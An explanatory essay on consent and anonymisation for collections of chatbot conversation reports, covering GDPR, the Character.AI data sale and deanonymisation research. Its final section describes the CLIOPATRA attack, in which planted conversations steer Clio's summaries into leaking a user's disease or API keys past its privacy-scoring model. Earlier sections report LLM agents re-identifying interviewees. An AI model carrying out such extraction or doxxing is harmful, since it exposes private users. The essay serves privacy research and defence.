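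Giving feedback is voluntary, but users may not realise how much they are sending. Suppose Ilse has switched training off and one evening gives a thumbs-down to an answer about her father's move. In Gemini, she might also send that morning's chat about her own health. The companies' help pages explain these rules, but an annoyed user is unlikely to read them before clicking. Ilse also only wants to complain about one answer. The companies have a good reason to want the whole conversation, because a fault such as flattery may not be visible in one reply. That justifies reading the conversation to find the fault. Training on it may help to fix the fault, but a developer can ask for consent to that separately.

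An invitation to a named study comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Anthropic has used Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which an AI model conducts the interview, to ask almost 81,000 people in 159 countries how AI affects them. Before participants agree, Anthropic tells them how it plans to use their answers. They know they are taking part in research, and people can use Claude without being interviewed.

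The permitted uses of Anthropic's interviews with users are broad and have grown. For interviews in December 2025, Anthropic could use the answers for research and to improve its models, and could publish the results, but only its own staff had access. For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic may also share answers with selected outside researchers or journalists, and may combine them with summaries of how the person uses Claude. Publication and sharing depend on choices people make during the session, which is much better than asking for a single yes to every use. But Anthropic still lists model training as a possible use in its extra privacy policy for interviews, which someone happy to help social scientists may not want.

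Academic researchers often ask participants to consent to less. The consent screen in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), a study of how people want AI to behave, states the study's purpose, the 20 responses participants will give, the personal details the researchers will collect and the 10 to 14 minutes it will take.

People can't consent to a risk nobody has explained to them. Anthropic published its interviews with 1,250 professionals, who had consented to publication, and *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) then described how AI agents could re-identify participants.

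Data donation is a related form of consent in which people give researchers copies of their own records. Moore and colleagues obtained some of their logs of delusional spirals this way. Donors know who will receive the file and can look through it first. They may still not remember what a year of conversations contains, and few people will go to the trouble.

### How specific should consent be?

On one view, an administrator needs separate consent for each use because each use has its own risks. An engineer who reads a conversation to find out why the chatbot flattered the user will probably forget it within a week, but a company that has trained a model on the conversation can't easily remove it from the model. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) applies this view to messaging apps. It argues that agreeing to use the app shouldn't count as agreeing to use an AI assistant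 inside it, and that people should be able to use the assistant, where possible, without letting the company train on what they write.

Asking users to consent to each use separately has two problems. The most valuable uses are often ones that nobody foresaw. In 2025, for example, nobody would have known to ask permission to count the word "goblin". Users who face a dozen boxes will also soon tick them without reading. Researchers can reduce both problems by asking users who may see the conversation and what they may do with it, and leaving the research question open. Whether someone publishes her chats matters far more to Ilse than whether a program counts goblins or compliments in them.

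Philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that every setting has norms about what information people share and where it may go next, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor can properly send a diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Under this theory, a developer may read Ilse's report to fix the flattery, since that is why she sent it, but selling the report to a care-home company would be wrong even if the terms of service allowed it.

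Some expectations about chatbots are already clear, but critics can object that chatbots are too new to have settled norms. Ilse talks to hers partly as she would to a friend and partly as she would to a nurse. Friends and nurses follow different rules about secrets, and a company that can choose the comparison will choose the one that suits it. An administrator can investigate the less clear expectations by describing a proposed use to a random sample of users and asking whether it would surprise them. If it would surprise many of them, the administrator should explicitly ask contributors about that use.

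Dynamic consent, an idea from medical research, lets contributors log in to see how researchers are using their data and revise their choices as new projects come up. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* similarly recommends that companies renew consent from time to time. Revisiting consent suits a pool of reports because the administrator can't know in advance what it will want to study.

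The drawback is that many people ignore repeated requests, so somebody has to decide how to treat their silence. If silence counts as consent, dynamic consent becomes another opt-out. A better rule is that silence leaves old permissions in place and grants no new ones. Researchers could keep using Ilse's report to study flattery, but would need her consent before sending it to a university. The administrator would still lose many contributors at each new request, and those who kept answering would be increasingly unusual.

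Some philosophers argue that low-risk uses of data need no consent. Someone who can save a drowning child and would only get their shoes wet has a duty to do it. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Barbara Sahakian argued in 2016 that this duty of easy rescue extends to health records, because research on them can greatly benefit others while burdening each patient very little. The argument could apply to chat logs too. If a program can detect that a model is encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and nobody has to read the conversations, each user gives up very little.

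Even if users ought to share their chats, that doesn't obviously give anyone the right to take them without consent. Perhaps I ought to give £5 to a famine appeal, but the charity may not take it from my wallet. Chats can also be more intimate than medical records, and a developer profits from a better model. Defenders of collecting chats without consent can reply that governments compel small contributions when everyone benefits, as with a census, and that a count is of little use if the people most affected refuse to be included.

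That reply is much stronger for a public body under independent supervision than for a company that judges its own risks to be low. At most, it seems to justify producing counts that can't expose anyone, for public benefit and with approval from someone outside the company. It doesn't justify training a commercial model on people's chats.

When Ilse presses the report button, she could therefore be asked for only one permission at first, for staff to read her report and investigate the flattery. Before giving it, she could see exactly what will be sent and delete parts of it. Training, sharing with outside researchers and publication could each have a separate checkbox, unticked by default. Staff should investigate her report even if she leaves all three unticked.

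### How asking changes behaviour

People may behave differently once they know what will happen to their data. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested this in *Opting In?* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs the second player money.

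WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five earlier experiments by the same researchers, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. People who thought their decisions would teach an AI to play the game were more likely to hold out for a fair share. The new experiments tested what happens when people have a choice about the training and can read about it.

In the first, the researchers told some participants about the AI training and not others. They also varied whether people could opt in, and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. People who opted in without reading it played much like those who didn't know about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

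The second experiment compared brief explanations with detailed ones. People spent about as long on either, and their behaviour changed by a similar amount.

Treiman and colleagues had suspected that people who consent might differ from those who don't. Their results give little sign of this, since people who opted in without reading the information behaved much like those who were unaware. Participants who had read it behaved differently, but they chose for themselves whether to read it, so fair-minded people may have been more curious. A game about small sums is also weak evidence of how many people would share conversations about their divorce.

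If the finding carries over to chatbots, a pool will contain two kinds of conversation. A user who has read that researchers may study her chats might leave out embarrassing details, while one who clicked "agree" without reading will write as she always has. An administrator could record which notice each contributor saw and when, and check whether her conversations changed afterwards. A longer notice would probably not help. It would also be wrong to keep people uninformed to get more natural data, because someone who behaves differently after reading a notice has shown that the information mattered to her.

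### Voluntary participation and a representative pool

Making it easier to refuse may make the pool less representative of all users. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 companionship users and 10,000 programmers. It flatters 30% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 25% of users overall. The administrator asks everyone for permission to study their chats, and 10% of the companionship users and 40% of the programmers agree. If flattered users in each group are as likely to agree as the others, the rate of flattery in the pool is 22%, and weighting the two groups equally brings it back to 25%.

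Now suppose the flattered companionship users have the most private conversations, and only 6% of them agree, compared with 12% of the other companionship users. The pool then contains 180 flattered companionship users out of 1,020, or about 18% instead of 30%. Weighting now gives an overall figure of about 19%, and no one could detect the mistake from the pool alone.

An administrator could avoid this by making participation compulsory, but people who know they can't refuse may stop telling the chatbot private things or switch to another one. Asking for less is usually better. Many people who would never share a transcript would answer one anonymous question about whether the chatbot flatters them. An administrator who asks a random sample that question can compare their answers with those of people who shared their chats, and so get some idea of how unusual the sharers are.

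Payment would also raise participation, although a large enough payment puts pressure on people who need the money. Separate boxes may help more, since someone who objects only to training can still let staff investigate her report. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) gives some support for this. Its interviewees were unhappy that their data had gone into training AI, but none described being reluctant to take part in research deliberately.

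### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Consent usually relies on the company that asked for it still being there to keep its promises. Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the original plan covered private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, along with the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The proposed agreement didn't require the first bidder to keep the existing privacy protections. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected.

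Users had received contradictory information about what they were agreeing to. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and quoted the chatbot telling users that it wouldn't share their conversations without their "explicit permission" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). When consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it promised that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). A user who believed the chatbot over the privacy policy had not given informed consent to a sale.

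On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). It denied selling to a data buyer, saying the new owner will keep running the app and users will keep their characters and chat histories. The terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data. The court will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

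Continuity benefits users who would hate to lose their chats, but the company could let users choose whether to move or delete their histories before the sale closes. The exclusion of minors will presumably also miss teenagers who gave a false date of birth. Anyone who runs a pool of reports can avoid a similar dispute by promising at the start that a new owner will have to ask contributors for consent again, and that the administrator will delete the reports if the pool closes.

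### People who can't simply agree

#### Other people in the conversation

Ilse can't agree on behalf of her father. Google asks Gemini users to get permission before recording people in a live chat, but hardly anyone would ask permission before mentioning a parent's illness. An administrator can't contact everyone named in a transcript either, because a letter to her father might reveal what Ilse had said about him.

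The best remedy is to reduce what anyone learns about him. The panel that Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested could replace a name with a label or a fake name, or keep only the year from a date of birth. A report button could offer the same options for other people's details before Ilse sends the report. "A parent with a serious illness" may be enough for a reviewer to judge whether the chatbot should have praised her plan.

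#### A relative who reports

A wife may notice that her husband has stopped seeing his friends and talks to a chatbot until three in the morning. She is entitled to report what she has seen, but not to submit his transcripts without asking him. The administrator should not respond to her report by opening his account or telling her what it contains, because a controlling partner could then use the reporting channel for surveillance. Reviewers can often test her claim by checking, on a fresh account, whether the chatbot discourages people from seeing their friends. A threat to someone's life may justify more intrusion, with the aim of protecting that person.

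#### Users in crisis

Someone in a crisis may be unable to weigh up a consent notice, and shouldn't have to. The chatbot should first help them through the crisis. But leaving all such conversations out of the pool would also be a mistake, because a fault can do the most harm in them.

Safety review and research should be treated separately. Safety staff may have to look at a conversation at once. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user has not allowed training in general. Research can usually wait, so an administrator could ask the user for consent some weeks later, when she is better able to decide, and treat no reply as a refusal. Even a tactful request might remind her of a terrible evening, so it should be easy to ignore.

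#### Minors

Parents can decide whether OpenAI trains on conversations from a teenager's linked account. Training and research should probably require the teenager's agreement as well, because she knows better than her parents what the conversations contain.

Requiring parents to approve every report would be harmful, though. Suppose a chatbot gives a 15-year-old advice on how to hide an eating disorder. If she has to show her mother the conversation before reporting it, she may never report it. The administrator could accept the report without the mother's approval and use it only to investigate the danger. OpenAI's alerts for parents are a useful model. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes them as warning that a teenager may be at risk of self-harm, but not including the conversation.

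#### Public posts

Dai and colleagues could hardly have asked permission from every Reddit user whose posts they studied. People who post in public expect strangers to read them, so counting topics seems acceptable. Building a profile of one person's breakdown from three years of her posts would be different, even though each post was public. Quoting her word for word can have a similar effect, because a reader can search for the quotation and find her other posts.

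Some people object even to the less intrusive uses. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media posts about harms from AI, includes a complaint from someone who had just learned that a company had trained on two years of their comments. Researchers also can't assume that people who didn't opt out were content. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) uses the term "delegated consent" for signals that a platform or other intermediary sets on its users' behalf. If a platform chooses the default for everyone, the signal on a post may not show what its writer wanted.

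#### Bug reports

A bug report can contain as much private information as a chat, because the diagnostic files engineers ask for record much of what a computer has been doing. *Radar AI Training* quotes a developer who tried to send such a file and found a new sentence in Apple's privacy notice saying that, by submitting the file, he agreed that Apple might use it to train its AI models. He complained that Apple had hidden this among its other privacy messages and that he could refuse only by not filing the report.

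This fails the tests of voluntariness and specific purpose, because the developer had to accept an unrelated use to get a fault fixed. Apple may also receive fewer reports as a result. *Radar AI Training* advises people to send diagnostic files only from a clean test machine, which may not have the fault at all. The developer could have accepted a model that helps Apple's engineers sort bug reports, so a narrower request might have kept him as a contributor.

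### Legal bases in the European Union

European law doesn't always require consent to use personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who uses such data needs a legal basis, and consent is one of six. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, a company has to show that it needs the data for a lawful aim and that the person's interests don't outweigh that aim.

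When a company relies on consent, the GDPR's conditions are close to the ethical ones. Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and silence doesn't count. An opt-out setting therefore can't establish consent, and a developer that trains on users' data by default needs another legal basis.

Google relies on a contract when Gemini answers a question, and on legitimate interests when it uses chats to improve its models, fix bugs or do research. It asks for consent for a few features, such as using people's voice recordings to improve its services. For research with interview answers, Anthropic lists consent "where requested", scientific research and legitimate interests. Scientific research isn't one of the GDPR's six legal bases, although the regulation relaxes some of its rules for research. A participant who withdraws consent won't necessarily stop a use that rests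 on legitimate interests.

Using information about health, sex life, religion or political opinions needs a further justification, such as explicit consent, because legitimate interests alone are not enough. Many of the conversations that matter most to a pool, including Ilse's, contain such information.

The EU's rules on using personal data for AI may soon change. EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new article would expressly allow companies to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Many developers already rely on this basis for training, but its legality has been disputed. In *AI*, the privacy campaigners at noyb object that the change would create "massive loopholes" for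 AI companies.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides then have to negotiate with the European Commission. Even if the article stays in the final law, it may not help an outside body that only collects complaints about a chatbot, because that body neither develops nor operates the AI.

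## Can a contributor be identified from an anonymised transcript?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so an administrator that could make its reports truly anonymous would avoid many of these legal questions. But removing names can leave other identifying details, like the lighthouse in Ilse's transcript, and someone who talks to a chatbot for months will mention many of them.

### How ordinary details add up

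Suppose Ilse's country has 600,000 teachers. About 6,000 of them work in her district, 120 of those look after a sick parent, and only one has a father who kept a lighthouse. Together, these details identify Ilse. Even common kinds of information can be enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known estimate that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of people in the United States.

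Removing names may not prevent identification. In an early example, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by more than 650,000 people in August 2006 for researchers to use, identifying each person only by a number. Barbaro and Zeller (2006), in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, followed one user who had searched for "numb fingers", "dog that urinates on everything", landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and several people called Arnold. The reporters soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers (quoted in Schneier, 2006, *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*). She often looked up her friends' illnesses, so a stranger reading the list might have wrongly concluded that she had them. AOL withdrew the file within days, but people had already copied it.

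Two decades later, Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave 40 of the AOL search histories to an AI agent with web access (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026). They chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and left out any in which people searched for their own names. The researchers could confirm ten of the agent's identifications from public evidence.

Conversations with a chatbot can reveal more than searches because the chatbot asks questions. In Ko and colleagues' example, a search for knee pain reveals little, but a user whose chatbot asks how the injury happened may explain when, where and during which sport. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly says in the university's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) that people answering an AI interviewer reveal themselves gradually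 and may not realise how much they have said.

People keep making these disclosures for as long as they keep chatting. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied 1.24 million messages from people who had donated their ChatGPT histories, and found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. On average, only 52% of a person's disclosures came in the first half of their history.

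More details make a person easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts about films into two sets and tested whether an AI system could match them. At a setting where 90% of its matches were right, the system matched 3.1% of users whose two sets had only one film in common, but 48.1% of those whose sets shared ten or more.

Ko and colleagues also tested 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, after masking names, email addresses and file paths. The agent correctly named one member of the group. The workplace, research topic and dates together identified this person, though no single detail was enough. Most of the other conversations pointed only to a broad group of people. The result isn't an identification rate of one in 30, because nobody knew how many people had written the conversations.

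### Anthropic's published interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published the 1,250 interviews about work after removing some identifying details. The participants were 125 scientists, 125 creative professionals and 1,000 people from the general workforce. Several groups of researchers have since tried to find out how many of the participants could be identified.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li focused on the scientists, whom the AI interviewer had asked to describe a recent research project. She selected the 24 interviews that mentioned published work and linked six of them to specific publications. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have only one author, whereas a paper with five authors would only narrow the choice to five people. Ko and colleagues also found six matches among the scientists, but nobody can tell whether they were the same six.

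Lermen and colleagues selected 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent proposed names for 11 and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers rejected two names because the transcripts contradicted those people's academic profiles, which left nine.

Li and Jianing Wen then studied the full set of 1,250 interviews. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports 43 matches, or 3.4%, compared with 25% in Li's first study and 27% in the study by Lermen and colleagues.

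Most of this gap comes from the choice of interviews. Li's six matches are 25% of the interviews she selected but 4.8% of the 125 scientists. Lermen and colleagues matched nine of the 125, or 7.2%. Scientists also publish detailed descriptions of their work under their own names, which few office workers do. Wen and Li found a higher match rate among the scientists than in the other two groups, and only three of their matches were creative professionals.

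The studies also counted matches differently, with Li counting links to publications and the others counting people. In Wen and Li's first search, the model gave 124 confident answers, but in 60 of those it had only found Anthropic's dataset online. Wen and Li generally kept a name only if the model reached it in at least three of four separate attempts.

None of these percentages is a true identification rate, because the researchers had no list of participants to check against. A convincing match may be wrong, and a person no model found may still be identifiable. The percentages may also rise over time. In one of Li's cases, the project was probably still under review, and its publication could make the scientist identifiable.

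Being identified could hurt these people at work, since some had criticised colleagues or admitted to lacking confidence in their technical skills. Anthropic reminded Li that participants had consented, and called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

### A test with known answers

To measure accuracy properly, Wen and Li needed transcripts about people whose names they knew. They chose 822 people who had invited questions about their lives on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model collected facts from these pages and wrote an invented interview with each person about using AI at work, modelled on Anthropic's interviews. The researchers told the model to hint at identifying details instead of stating them, and removed any direct identifiers it still included. When 30 people tried to tell a sample of the invented interviews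 from real ones, they were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The five best named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of these used open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, so a company can't rely on its own safeguards to prevent this use. The stronger models' confidence was also a good guide to whether their answers were correct. Among the six best combinations with web search, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct.

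The researchers tested four models with and without web search, and all four did better with it. Without it, three of them still identified 15% to 28% of the people, using what they had learned in training. Taking down a web page may therefore not protect the person it describes.

The risk varied greatly by occupation. Averaged across the combinations, confident answers correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer, research area and publications together point to one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

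They then tested several ways of disguising a transcript. For this they used 143 interviews, all of which at least one model had already identified, so the starting figure is much higher than 48%:

| Change to the transcript | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names of people, places and organisations masked | 62.0% |
| Names masked and the text paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Passages removed that a specially trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% |
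| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking names did little to prevent identification because the remaining description of a person's job and projects was often distinctive. At least one model identified the subject in 85% of the masked interviews. Falsifying details worked better on average, but at least one model still identified the subject in 69% of cases. Some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview and treated them as transcription errors.

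These figures shouldn't be applied to ordinary chatbot users. Everyone in the test had chosen to publish information about themselves, and the invented interviews were based on that information. More than half of the 822 were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors or actors. A stranger with an AI agent might never find Ilse, who may have no web page. The test also didn't examine whether people who already know a contributor, such as Ilse's neighbours, could recognise them.

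### Guessing a trait and naming a person

A reader can also learn a contributor's traits, such as age or religion, without identifying her. Zaman and Garimella tested this with the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had stated their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people directly revealed traits such as age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model to infer each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest.

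Zaman and Garimella's results for each group imply that Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, correctly guessed the country of 81% of people, the gender of 76% and the age bracket of 52%. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right for 43%, 66% and 40%. The model therefore did much better than this baseline on country, partly because Brazilians often write in Portuguese, but only modestly better on gender. Zaman and Garimella acknowledge that stronger models might do better.

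The model's mistakes often followed stereotypes. It tended to treat technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and correctly identified only half of the women as women. It also took technical skill and fluent English as signs that people lived in the West. It correctly placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

Such errors matter to an administrator who wants to compare groups without asking people about themselves. About 34% of the users in this study were women, but the model would have estimated about 22%. An administrator who used the model to test whether women were overrepresented among people reporting flattery could easily get the wrong answer.

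Inferring a trait is usually less dangerous than naming someone, because a description like "a woman in Brazil aged 25 to 34" fits millions of people. But a neighbour who recognises Ilse from the lighthouse might also work out from her questions about numb hands that she fears she has inherited her father's disease. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) distinguishes two privacy harms. One is linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude. The other is learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, even if that fact never appears in the data.

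The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has also drafted guidelines on anonymisation that cover both dangers. It adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* explains the three tests the draft proposes. The data must contain no combination of details that is unique to one person, nobody must be able to link it to other data about the same person, and it must not support any specific and meaningful conclusion about that person.

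Ilse's transcript fails the first test because of the lighthouse. One approach in the EDPB (2026) draft would have the administrator consider each recipient separately, according to what that recipient can do. A shortened transcript might then count as anonymous for a university abroad but not for the developer, which could look for the same conversation in its own logs.

### What each protection costs the investigation

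Psychologists face a similar problem when they share interviews with other researchers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Practical Protections* describes how they must balance making a transcript anonymous with keeping it useful. A chatbot report is still useful if a reviewer can tell whether the chatbot did something wrong.

Suppose Ilse reports that her father's disease has weakened his legs and that her flat is up three flights of stairs. In March, the chatbot warned her that he might not manage the stairs. In June, a week after an update, she wrote, "Please tell me I'm doing the right thing," and it called the same plan "wonderful". Her report is good evidence of flattery, but many of its details could also help someone identify her.

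#### Redaction

The reviewer can judge whether the plan is sensible without the names, the village or the lighthouse. But deleting the disease and the stairs would hide why the praise was wrong, and deleting the dates would hide that the chatbot changed its answer after an update. Software that looks for identifying passages may remove ones an investigator needs, so a person who understands the complaint should check what it deletes.

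#### Rewriting

A rewritten report could preserve the reason for concern by mentioning "a parent who can't manage stairs" and "an upper-floor flat". But a chatbot's answer can depend on the exact wording of the request. If Ilse's plea became "What do you think of this plan?", the developer might run the new version, see no flattery and wrongly close the report.

Falsifying details is even riskier. Saying the flat was on the ground floor, for example, would make the chatbot's praise look reasonable. A false detail can also make the report seem to be about someone else. Wen and Li warn that a defence that leads an attacker to the wrong person only shifts the harm to that person.

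#### Sharing only the model's replies

An administrator could delete everything Ilse wrote and send the developer only the chatbot's side. This works for faults visible in the reply itself, such as stray Thai characters or a claim to have a human body. But a reviewer of Ilse's transcript would see the chatbot call a plan wonderful and wouldn't know what the plan was or that she had begged for reassurance.

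The chatbot's replies can also identify a contributor. Chatbots often repeat what users have told them, so a reply such as "Your father looked after that lighthouse for thirty years" would undo much of the anonymisation.

#### Withholding the text

The administrator could keep the transcript and tell the developer only that a user had reported flattery about a family decision after the June update. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which withholding supposedly anonymous records was generally the only effective protection, and they think written text may need similar treatment.

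The developer could still count such reports and notice a sudden increase, but it couldn't rerun the conversation, compare the answers from March and June, or check whether Ilse's old request for encouragement had caused the praise. It would have to rely on the administrator's judgement that the report was sound.

#### Controlled access

Controlled access lets approved people study the transcript without receiving a copy to keep. They might read it on the administrator's system, under an agreement that forbids them to identify contributors. Zaman and Garimella recommend such arrangements for sharing chat logs. Ilse's reviewer would have all the evidence, including the warning in March. But the investigation would probably be slower, and Ilse would have to trust everyone with access. Outside researchers would also need permission to see the transcript if they wanted to check the conclusion.

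A stricter version keeps the text from the researchers altogether. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups write questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations per group. The researchers received only counts and cluster summaries, which also carry privacy risks.

Researchers who can't read the conversations also can't easily tell when Claude has misunderstood one. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where the chatbot behaved well. If a researcher asked how the chatbot had flattered each user, Claude could therefore report flattery in every conversation. Letting Claude answer "it didn't" would help, but the researcher still couldn't check Claude's judgement against Ilse's transcript.

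#### Replacing the transcript with a test

An administrator can sometimes avoid sharing the transcript by using it to design a test. A reviewer with access to Ilse's report could invent a conversation about another family with a similar problem, keeping the stairs and the plea for reassurance, and use it in the comparison of versions described earlier. If the flattery appears, the developer can investigate it without Ilse's transcript. But a short test probably won't reproduce flattery that depends on months of earlier chats, and the developer would then need controlled access to the original, with Ilse's permission.

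## Can a summary of many conversations expose one person?

A summary of several hundred conversations is usually much safer to share than a transcript, because it describes what the conversations have in common. But software has to write the summary from private text, and a detail from one conversation can remain after all the steps meant to remove it. An outsider may even be able to extract such a detail.

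### How Clio produces a summary

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, starts with a random sample of conversations. Suppose one of them is Ilse's, about moving her father into her flat.

A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out names and other private details, so its answer for Ilse might be "The user wants reassurance about moving an ill parent into her home". The later steps use only this answer, so they don't receive the detail about the lighthouse if the model has followed its instructions.

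Clio then groups conversations whose answers have similar meanings. Ilse's conversation might join 140 others about caring for elderly parents, and from then on Clio describes the group instead of her. It drops any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts. Without the account minimum, someone who wrote about the same lighthouse 60 times could fill a group alone.

A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group, with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short description. It is told to leave out private details. Another model then scores the description for privacy. A score of 1 means the description could identify one person, and a 3 means it might narrow the search to a few thousand people, which Anthropic considers acceptable. Clio removes descriptions that score 1 or 2.

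In the 2024 paper *Clio*, Anthropic ran this scoring model on 5,000 sampled conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the answers and none of the group descriptions. Anthropic also tested the scoring model on 1,237 examples, about half of which had invented private details added, and it classified 98% correctly. The summaries were also fairly accurate. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic, but only 84% in a similar test on harmful topics.

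These are good results for ordinary use, but they depend on what the scoring model classifies as private. The figures leave out any kind of leak it misses. The tests also didn't include anyone trying to make the system fail.

Clio's minimum group sizes and final privacy check apply only to research and general analysis. For safety work, Anthropic runs a version without them. According to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, staff can link these results to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised people may see them.

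### An attack on a copy of Clio

*CLIOPATRA* tested whether an attacker could make Clio reveal a detail from one person's conversation. The researchers built a local copy of the system and gave it 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection. They then added 100 invented medical chats as targets and attacked them one at a time.

The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attacker could read the finished summaries and add their own conversations to the pool. Planted conversations can make one person's chat look like part of a large group and steer the group's description towards the details of that chat, so requiring a minimum group size gives little protection against them.

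When the copy ran on Qwen, a family of open-weight models, the attacker extracted a disease from 65% of the target chats and was right 98.4% of the time. When it ran on Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the instructions, the attacker extracted a disease from only 17% of the chats but was right every time. A model that guessed from age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of the targets, with no way to tell which guesses were correct.

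The attack worked less often in larger pools. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it succeeded for 26% of targets in a pool of 1,000 conversations, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. Anthropic's own studies usually cover more than 100,000 conversations, so the risk to any one person would probably be even smaller. But even in the largest pool, all the diseases the attack extracted were correct.

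The automated privacy check failed to flag any of the 163 descriptions from which the researchers had already extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top score. The reasons in its output were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common information. But common details can identify someone in combination, as Ilse's do.

Anthropic argues that using several layers is safer because a leak would have to get past all of them. If four layers each missed one leak in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one leak in 10,000 would get through. But Clio's layers rely heavily on language models with similar instructions, so a leak that one model overlooks may well get past the others, as *Clio* acknowledged in 2024.

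Besides illnesses, the attack can reveal API keys, which work like passwords for online services. In another test with Claude models, the researchers extracted the keys from 56% of a set of invented programming chats. Those chats asked the model to reproduce the key exactly, so they were probably easier targets than most.

### Anthropic's response and the August 2026 audit

The researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic before publishing. Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. *CLIOPATRA* argues that these measures won't be enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy, since filters miss things and an attacker can disguise what they extract. That argument can be judged on its merits, though one of the paper's three authors works at Google and helped develop a rival system that offers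 such a guarantee.

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a privacy audit by a group at Imperial College London. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, with more on offer, to try to identify users from the summaries Anthropic had prepared for outside researchers. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one summary to a popular open-source project because the summary repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach, since the link exposed no person or organisation, but it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

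The testers worked only from published material. Anthropic had considered attacks using planted conversations and judged them impractical. An attacker would have to guess a study's sampling period and research question, get enough planted conversations into the random sample, and get the resulting description past software and human reviewers.

*CLIOPATRA* objects that the audit therefore didn't test the attack it describes. Outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, which gives them an opportunity that ordinary outsiders lack. The paper also disputes that volume is much of an obstacle, citing an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious users already send Claude huge numbers of conversations.

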